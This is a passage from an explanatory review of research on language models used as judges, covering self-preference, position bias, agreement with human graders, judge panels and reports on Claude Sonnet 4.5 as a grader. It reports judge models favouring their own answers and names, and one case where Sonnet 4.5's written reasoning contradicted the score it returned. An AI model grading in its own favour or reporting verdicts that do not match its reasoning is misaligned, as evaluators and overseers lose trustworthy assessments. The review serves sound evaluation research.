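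The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These effects were small, around 0.02 when average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the effects could change which of them ranks first. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other model families.

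The human ratings were noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most answers received high marks, and agreement beyond chance was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When the ratings don't fully capture an answer's quality, some of the effect of that quality can show up in the regression as self-preference. This would exaggerate self-preference most for the models that write the best answers, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest of the nine. The method also assumes that people and judges prefer the same styles. If a judge rates its own formatting style more highly than people do, the difference appears as self-preference.

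### Wrong answers by other models

Neither design tests whether a judge makes the same mistakes when it didn't write the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added this control to four earlier experiments. Suppose a judge answered the penicillin question with "Fleming, 1929". The method has three steps:

1. Show the judge its own wrong answer beside another model's correct "Fleming, 1928", and record the probability that it chooses its own.
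2. Replace "Fleming, 1929" with a third model's wrong answer, keep the correct one, and record the probability that the judge chooses the wrong answer again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge is simply confused about the date, both probabilities will be high and the difference between them will be close to zero. On tasks without a correct answer, other language models decided which of two answers was worse.

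Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of them, with the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong or worse answer | Difference from another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
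| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Some judges still showed substantial self-preference, which is not apparent from the average because it includes negative differences, counted as reductions of more than 100%. Qwen2.5 72B kept nearly a third of its apparent self-preference on MMLU, and Gemma 2 9B kept more than half on AlpacaEval.

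The result for GPT-4 reverses an influential early finding. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference on news summaries to models' ability to recognise their own text. With the control, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. But "worse" here means worse than the competing summary, and the size of that gap may vary, so the control is less reliable for summaries than for questions with a correct answer.

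The same model can also favour its own answers in one experiment and not in another. Llama 3.3 70B had a self-preference score of −0.151 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it strongly favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU. A model's self-preference score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the method.

### Whether more capable judges are fairer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and found that their accuracy as judges rose strongly with their ability to do the tasks. Even an accurate judge can favour its own answers, however. Mahbub and Feng found that DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong.

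Part of that drop could reflect hard questions. However, Roytburg and colleagues also found more self-preference in larger models after controlling for difficulty. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family:

| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers tested | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | +2.8 |
| 7 | 111 | +10.3 |
| 14 | 70 | +12.9 |
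| 32 | 66 | +17.1 |
| 72 | 50 | +19.3 |

The larger models had fewer wrong answers of their own to favour, but this didn't fully offset their stronger bias. The differences amount to about five extra votes for a wrong answer from the smallest model and about ten from the largest. The pattern was less regular on mathematics.

Among models from different developers, a model's capability hardly predicts how fairly it judges its own answers. Yang and colleagues tested whether 20 models could recognise the better answer when the gap in quality was large. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat and Grok 4 Fast had similar results on this test (87% and 85%), but their self-preference scores were +0.307 and +0.035.

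Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both strong reasoning models, were right only 51% and 55% of the time. The gaps were obvious, so the more likely cause is the required single-letter reply, which may not suit such models. This makes their self-preference scores hard to interpret. The newest judges in these three experiments also date from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

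### The dictionary experiment

Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) report a much larger figure in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Four language models wrote definitions of words, then compared them with one another and with definitions from five English dictionaries. In 8,000 comparisons where the judges weren't told who had written each definition, self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for the most biased judge.

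Hiding the names rules out a preference for a familiar name, but it doesn't show that the definitions were equally good or that the judge would have rejected a similar definition by another model. Even short, conventional definitions vary in length, precision and choice of detail, and a judge that prefers one kind of definition will probably write that kind. The 73.3-point figure is therefore best read as the combined effect of self-preference, a preference for certain kinds of definition, and any real difference in quality. The judges also picked whichever definition came first 65.7% of the time, which suggests that many verdicts depended little on quality.

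Comparing a judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings is a partial control. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers. Models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the other judges' average. GPT-4o was at the bottom of that range, although it had overrated its own answers relative to human ratings in *Play Favorites*. The other judges may have overrated GPT-4o even more than it overrated itself.

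### Possible causes

Self-recognition is the most studied explanation. Mahbub and Feng asked judges, in a separate prompt, which of two answers they had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its guess about authorship correlated strongly with its preference (0.63), but this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests the simpler explanation that a judge in effect answers the question again. The same model will usually give the same answer twice, so the judge would prefer its earlier answer because it still agrees with it.

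Mahbub and Feng tested recognition directly by replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human annotators saw no difference in quality. The judges became slightly worse at identifying their own answers and slightly less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. The change affected judges much more when one of the answers was their own than when both came from other models.

The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Without the difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Another test swapped the two answers' explanations. The three stronger models became more willing to choose the competitor's correct answer when it came with their own explanation. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on both agreement and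 style.

A model can favour its own answers even if it rarely identifies them as its own. Mistral Small 24B identified its own answers only 8% of the time, far below chance, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 73% of the verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the answers.

A judge could also prefer its own answers because their wording is familiar, without recognising them as its own. A language model can assign a probability to any text, and it usually assigns a high one to its own phrasing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. The synonym experiment fits this explanation too, since an unexpected synonym makes a sentence less predictable as well as harder to recognise.

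Models may favour answers from related models because shared training makes them write alike. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's average score, they found that every model rated its own captions higher than expected. Some related models also favoured one another, for example LLaVA-1.5, which favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues attribute this to reused components and overlapping training data, but they didn't vary either one, so the cause is uncertain.

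Developers also train models to have a particular character, meaning a set of dispositions and values. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg gave identical stories to judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character affected its scores mainly by changing its general standards. Judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own family, and belonging to the same family didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. Two judges with different characters can therefore disagree about a story even if neither favours its own work.

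### Remedies and their effects

Removing authors' names is easy but not enough to prevent self-preference, since the judges in the dictionary experiment saw no names. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research in which showing the real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in small ones.

Disguising the writing style has a modest effect. Replacing two words with synonyms made four additional judges that Mahbub and Feng tested 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate when their own answer was wrong. But a judge that favours its own answers less will also reject some correct ones. When the researchers included those cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop, 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3. Rewriting code in a different style helped Llama 3.3 70B more, raising its accuracy from 39% to 50% when its own program was wrong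 and GPT-4o's was right.

Yang and colleagues instead changed the judge's instructions, asking it to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The reduction was 69.9% in LongCat, so it must have averaged less than 20% in the other three. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also found that such reasoning had inconsistent effects, and that it increased self-preference in Qwen models.

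A team can avoid both self-preference and family preference by using a judge from a developer whose models are not being compared, such as a Gemini judge to compare a Claude model with a GPT model. The judge may still prefer the style of one of the two models. This approach is also impossible with a single judge when the comparison includes models from every major developer. If human ratings are available for some answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the judge's self-preference and family preference, then subtracting both from its scores.

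A team that has no human ratings can combine judges from several developers. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted panel reduced favouritism towards particular models while still agreeing with human ratings of captions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges. On 100 new prompts, models' ratings of themselves originally ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. After the network adjusted them, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

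Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. In Soumik's experiment, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly favoured markdown, so a panel of those three would probably favour it too.

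## Comparisons of judge models with human graders

Experiments with altered answers show what can sway a judge model, but not how often it grades ordinary answers correctly. Researchers can estimate that by comparing its grades with human grades of the same answers, but the estimate depends on which answers they choose and which people grade them.

Agreement also can't show a preference or mistake that the judge and the human share. If two equally good answers differ only in length and both graders pick the longer one, their agreement counts in the judge's favour. If both graders have the same wrong date for Fleming's discovery, they would agree that "Fleming, 1929" is correct.

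### When groups of people disagree

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares scores from one judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, with ratings from two groups of people. The ratings come from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems, which has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Both groups had the same instructions and rated coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

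Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. They apparently rated something different from what the experts rated, since their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, while the experts' ratings varied strongly with the system. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Larger judges from the same family came closer to the experts but not to the crowdworkers.

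The judge would have seemed useless if compared only with the crowdworkers, and fairly good if compared only with the experts. The experts are the better standard for comparing systems, because the crowdworkers' ratings barely distinguish one system from another. But the experts' ratings aren't necessarily right. The experts could see one another's first-round scores when they rated a second time, which probably made their ratings more alike. SummEval is also a single dataset, and few others keep the ratings of two groups separate.

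### The audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues published a much larger comparison in June 2026. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks:

- **MT-Bench:** 2,391 comparisons with human preferences as labels.
- **JudgeBench:** 350 pairs of answers with labels for objective correctness.
- **RewardBench:** 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for eight of the judges. Position bias is 0 for a judge that picks both positions equally often, and repeatability is 1 for a judge that gives the same verdicts on every run. Both measures come from MT-Bench.

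| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 | 0.988 |
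| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.041 | 0.935 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 | 0.992 |

The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so some of these judges might do better in ordinary use.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33 and 42 points below its raw agreement with the human labels. Most of this gap probably arises because the two measures treat ties differently, not because of chance agreement. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the gap averaged about 10 points, close to the 9 that chance agreement would produce.

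The judges' ranks also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper gives both). This fall is too large to be explained by small differences in kappa, since Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.283 and the best judge's was 0.875. Small differences can move a judge several places on MT-Bench, where neighbouring judges' kappas differ by less than 0.01 on average.

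The likelier reason is that the benchmarks measure different abilities. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but their kappas on JudgeBench rose with each generation, from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. MT-Bench has little room to show such progress because most of the 21 judges already agree with its human labels about as well as people agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed on 63% of its comparisons when ties counted, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. JudgeBench is therefore more informative for a team that needs a judge of correctness.

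The audit found almost no length bias, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. But in Soumik's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer of two equally good answers. The results could both be right, because the MT-Bench answers in the audit also differ in quality, and large differences in quality can hide a preference for length that only decides close cases. The audit's correlation is therefore only weak evidence that judges no longer reward length.

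### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible.

Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge in the audit, almost always gave the same verdict when it was shown the same two answers again in the same order. When the order was swapped, it changed its verdict in 19% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict in 12% and 22%, respectively.

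Minimax M2.7 favoured neither position overall, but swapping the order of the two responses changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts. Its verdicts were also the least repeatable of all the judges tested, so some of those changes were probably random.

All the judges in this audit ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability was to be expected.

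### False passes and false fails

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still distort a score in different ways. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this before choosing a judge for their benchmark of 413 legal research questions. Three attorneys and three judge models graded 45 answers to 15 of the questions, marking 341 rubric criteria as passed or failed. The researchers treated the attorneys' majority verdict as correct. The table shows false passes and false fails as shares of all 341 criteria.

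| Grader | Agreement with the attorney majority | False passes | False fails | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% |
| Attorney majority | | | | 67.7% |

The three judges made almost the same number of errors, 43 to 46 each. GPT-5.4, which Drozdov and colleagues chose as their judge, made nearly equal numbers of false passes and false fails, so it passed about as many criteria as the attorneys. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than three false fails for every false pass, which lowered the pass rate by about 7 points. Such strictness distorts scores more on Legal Research Bench than on most benchmarks, because an answer there has to meet every criterion to count as correct.

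GPT-5.4's overall pass rate can be close to the attorneys' for strong models but too high for weaker ones. It wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys passed and wrongly passed about 17% of those they failed. These errors nearly cancelled out only because the attorneys passed about two thirds of the criteria. If the same error rates held for a weaker model that met only 40% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 would pass about 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrongly failed about 15% and wrongly passed about 10%, would pass almost exactly 40%.

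Drozdov and colleagues report that all three judge models agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict more often than the attorneys agreed with one another (83.4%). This comparison favours the models, because a majority verdict is less erratic than a single attorney's. That rate implies that each attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, but this figure favours the attorneys, whose own votes helped to form the majority. The results support using these models as judges, but they don't show that the models are more reliable than an attorney.

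Other tasks have produced errors in the opposite direction. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but accepted invalid feedback too often. Chandak and colleagues also found that judges without a reference answer erred mostly by passing wrong answers. Judges are therefore not consistently strict or lenient, so a team has to measure the direction of error on its own task.

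The effect of a judge's errors also depends on what else a benchmark checks. *AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, for example when a user's instructions contradict each other. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the agent's final response and decides whether the agent declined or asked for clarification.

In about half of the benchmark's tasks, a program also checks whether the agent took the required action, such as sending an email. The agent must pass both checks, so the program can catch some of the judge's false passes but none of its false fails. The other tasks require only information, so the judge alone decides whether the agent passes.

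### Whether panels of judges help

A majority vote can correct individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judge models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 people served as the correct answer.

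Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were unrelated ($\bar{\phi} = 0$) and as one vote if they all made the same errors ($\bar{\phi} = 1$). The measured value was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

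The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation where each judge kept its error rates but erred independently, the panel was right on about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, and on three other tests the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, a team can identify the best judge only if it already has correct answers to test against. Without them, a panel is still better than a judge picked at random, since the nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test.

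All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Using a judge from another developer can avoid self-preference, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers, and a panel with only the best judge from each developer was worth 1.93 independent votes. Asking judges for step-by-step reasoning made their errors more alike.

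Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided, so a judge marked "wrong" can have sided with a large minority. But the panel also counted for only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut. None of the tests involved scoring long answers with a rubric, where judges' errors may be less alike.

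Judges can also fail together because a question is hard. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often two models failed together with how often they would if question difficulty were the only link between their errors. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of equally easy questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both should fail on about 1% of the questions, so both failing on 5% would suggest a common weakness. The researchers also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option, adjusting for wrong options that attract most models.

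Kuai and colleagues found that 18 models from six families did not make errors independently. Models that shared more errors also tended to endorse more wrong answers as judges, with correlations of about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on the mathematics test MATH-500. This fits the idea that a judge in effect answers the question itself, and so accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. These correlations don't prove that cause, but they are a reason to avoid judges that fail on the same questions as the models they grade.

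The researchers then gave less weight to judges whose errors resembled those of the other judges or of the model being graded. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Kohli had less success with weighted voting, and the most stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Those methods didn't account for which model had written the answer, and this may explain part of the difference.

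Calibrating judges with human labels can reduce error more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a method that estimates how often each judge accepts valid items and rejects invalid ones, then corrects a model's overall score for the judges' errors. With five human-labelled datasets for calibration, the largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model panel. The method can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

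### How often researchers check their judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed 3,334 papers on generating text, of which 679 used a judge model. Of those 679, 254 (37%) compared the judge with human graders, just under 8% of all the papers on generating text.

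By 2025, more papers used judge models (46%) than human evaluation (43%), but only 16% compared the two. Among the 179 papers that used both without comparing them, about three quarters had human graders and judge models assess at least one of the same qualities, so they could easily have made the comparison. These counts depend on language models having read the papers correctly. When researchers checked 90 papers by hand, they agreed with the model about whether a paper contained a comparison 89% of the time.

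A judge model that agrees with humans on overall quality may not agree with them on every criterion. In 70 papers that the researchers read themselves, judges' scores for overall quality correlated fairly strongly with human scores, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

A separate count suggests that practice is not steadily improving. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined research on long-form text at the EMNLP conference. The share of papers in which people and judge models assessed the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Papers that used human grades to check a judge model reported how those grades were obtained no better than other papers did.

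Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two models grade the same output.

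The second part addresses a common problem. If 90% of the answers in a test set are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The other two parts are weaker safeguards. Repeated runs would not have exposed Qwen 3 8B's position bias, and agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Norman and colleagues also recommend swapping the order of the answers and testing the judge on one benchmark of preferences and one of correctness.

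*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends 30 to 50 examples with human ratings. *Build an expert judge*, from the same documentation, advises checking that the experts agree with one another, with a kappa of at least 0.61. The attorneys in Legal Research Bench narrowly met that standard, with a kappa of 0.644, but the people who graded MT-Bench would have missed it, with a kappa of about 0.45.

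A set of 30 to 50 examples can expose a very poor judge, but it leaves wide margins of error. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of 40 examples, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 96%. It is even harder to measure whether the judge tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones. If 12 of the 40 answers are wrong, one more false pass raises the measured false-pass rate by about 8 percentage points.

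## Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge: reports from evaluations that used it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a language model that Anthropic released in September 2025. It can reply immediately or, with a setting called extended thinking, reason at length first. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, but many published scores still depend on grades from Sonnet 4.5. Researchers have used it to grade political answers, customer-service agents and student essays, so a bias in this model could affect all of those results.

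Most of the evidence comes from single evaluations that weren't designed to compare judges. These can show how often Sonnet 4.5 agreed with other graders on one task with one prompt, but usually not why they disagreed or whether it would do as well with other tasks or prompts. The audit of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues would be stronger evidence, but it covered Sonnet 4.6, not Sonnet 4.5. Several of the reports also come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its model performs.

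### The political even-handedness test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether chat models help users equally well on both sides of a political question. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy, and the other for one defending Republican health policy. The same model answers both prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful.

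The score depends on the probability that Sonnet 4.5 assigns to "C", the token for option C, as its next token (a word or part of a word). According to the repository for the test, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the threshold for passing is 0.5, and a model's score is the percentage of its pairs that pass. A pair at 0.51 therefore counts the same as one at 0.99.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers, but ordinary self-preference could not raise its score much, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. It also scored two competitors above itself. It may still have had a subtler advantage, because Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed and Sonnet 4.5 may apply a standard of balance that Claude models have learned to meet.

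A separate measure counts how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Sonnet 4.5 rates each answer from 1 to 5, and Anthropic adds the probabilities of a 4 and a 5. The main results again used a threshold of 0.5 for this sum, but Anthropic had to lower Sonnet 4.5's threshold to 0.1 to compare its ratings with GPT-5's. GPT-5 apparently gave high ratings much more readily, so the published figures, such as 35% for Sonnet 4.5's own answers, depend heavily on the judge and the threshold.

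Anthropic checked the grader by having Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Each correlation in the table compares the overall scores two graders gave the models.

| Compared with Sonnet 4.5 | Same verdict on even-handedness | Cohen's kappa | Correlation, even-handedness | Correlation, opposing views | Correlation, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
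| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in what Anthropic calls a similar evaluation. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people.

The 92% agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs were even-handed. With a kappa of 0.55, it implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. If the two models passed pairs equally often, each failed about 10% of them, and when one failed a pair, the other also failed it only about 60% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and recommends the human figure as the better comparison, but gives no kappa for the human graders. Their agreement may look lower partly because their pairs were more evenly split between passes and fails.

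These figures compare models with other models or people with other people, but never Sonnet 4.5 with a person, so they can't show whether its verdicts were correct. Its agreement with GPT-5 makes a quirk specific to Anthropic's models less likely, but models from different companies can make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, Sonnet 4.5's errors most resembled those of a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

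### The dispute over Llama 4

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic examined these cases by hand and describes them in the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Sonnet 4.5 failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example because it only observed that the issue is complex. In others, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure.

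Sonnet 4.5 seems right about the first kind of case. The grading criteria include whether the two answers are equally helpful, and an essay is more helpful than a refusal to discuss the topic. The criteria also include evidence and persuasiveness, which supports the model's stricter reading of the second kind.

Structure is harder to assess. A model that gives one side headings and bullet points and the other side plain paragraphs may be treating them unequally, or it may just have formatted two essays differently. If Sonnet 4.5 favors markdown as much as Sonnet 4 does, it could mistake a difference in formatting for unequal treatment. Anthropic's examination doesn't separate the two, so part of Llama 4's low score could reflect the judge's formatting preferences.

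### Agreement with people

Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, writes scenarios meant to provoke a chosen behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions, and runs them on a model. A judge model then scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To choose the judge, Anthropic labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 models.

Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels (0.86), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (0.75), GPT-5 (0.47) and o4-mini (0.27). With only 40 transcripts, Sonnet 4.5's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.87. Rank correlation also doesn't measure leniency, since adding two points to every score would leave it unchanged. Leniency matters for Bloom because it counts a behaviour as present when the score is at least 7.

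Sonnet 4.5's scores were closer to those of Opus 4.1 (0.85) and Haiku 4.5 (0.84) than to the human labels. Noise in the labels could explain some of that difference, but Claude models may also share a view of these behaviours that people only partly hold. The 94% agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on political answers is therefore weak evidence that either was correct.

In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts and Sonnet 4.5 sorted 50 records of a model's reasoning by the main heuristic used in each. Both experts agreed more with Sonnet 4.5 (kappa of 0.45 and 0.48) than with each other (0.37). The result suggests that the categories were hard to tell apart, which limits how much any grader's labels can be trusted. Fifty records are too few to show that Sonnet 4.5 was better than an expert.

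Two reports describe problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliability as a judge. In tests for *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on teaching second languages, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 97.4% of repeated runs and Sonnet 4.6 on 100%, and the researchers chose Sonnet 4.6. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem. The researchers had planned to use Sonnet 4.5 on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, but in early runs the model's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. They didn't see this in Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or any other model they tested, and replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5. A team that records only the score would miss such errors.

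### Self-preference

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with Sonnet 4.5, tests whether the model favours itself when it knows which option is its own. In one task, the model chose the best of several AI models from their benchmark scores. In the other, it chose its favourite from a set of poems, each labelled with the name of a different model. Anthropic rotated the names among the poems and ran control prompts with code names. It then measured how much more often the model chose an option when told that the option was its own.

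On the benchmark task, Sonnet 4.5 slightly favoured itself, Sonnet 4 favoured itself much more strongly, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. On the poems, all four models significantly favoured their own name, with Sonnet 4.5 doing so least. Because the names rotated, this shows a preference for the name rather than the style of writing.

Anthropic later repeated the test with Bloom and got the same ranking of the four models, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The ranking held when the researchers changed the number of examples, the length of the conversations and the evaluator's reasoning effort. More reasoning reduced the bias in Sonnet 4, not Sonnet 4.5, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The bias fell because Sonnet 4 more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose other models more evenly.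 Declining is reasonable in a conversation but doesn't help a researcher who needs a verdict on every answer.

The options in these results were named. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the answers were unnamed, Sonnet 4.5 favoured those of other models. The two findings are compatible, because a model can slightly favour its own name and still prefer other models' answers when it isn't told who wrote them.

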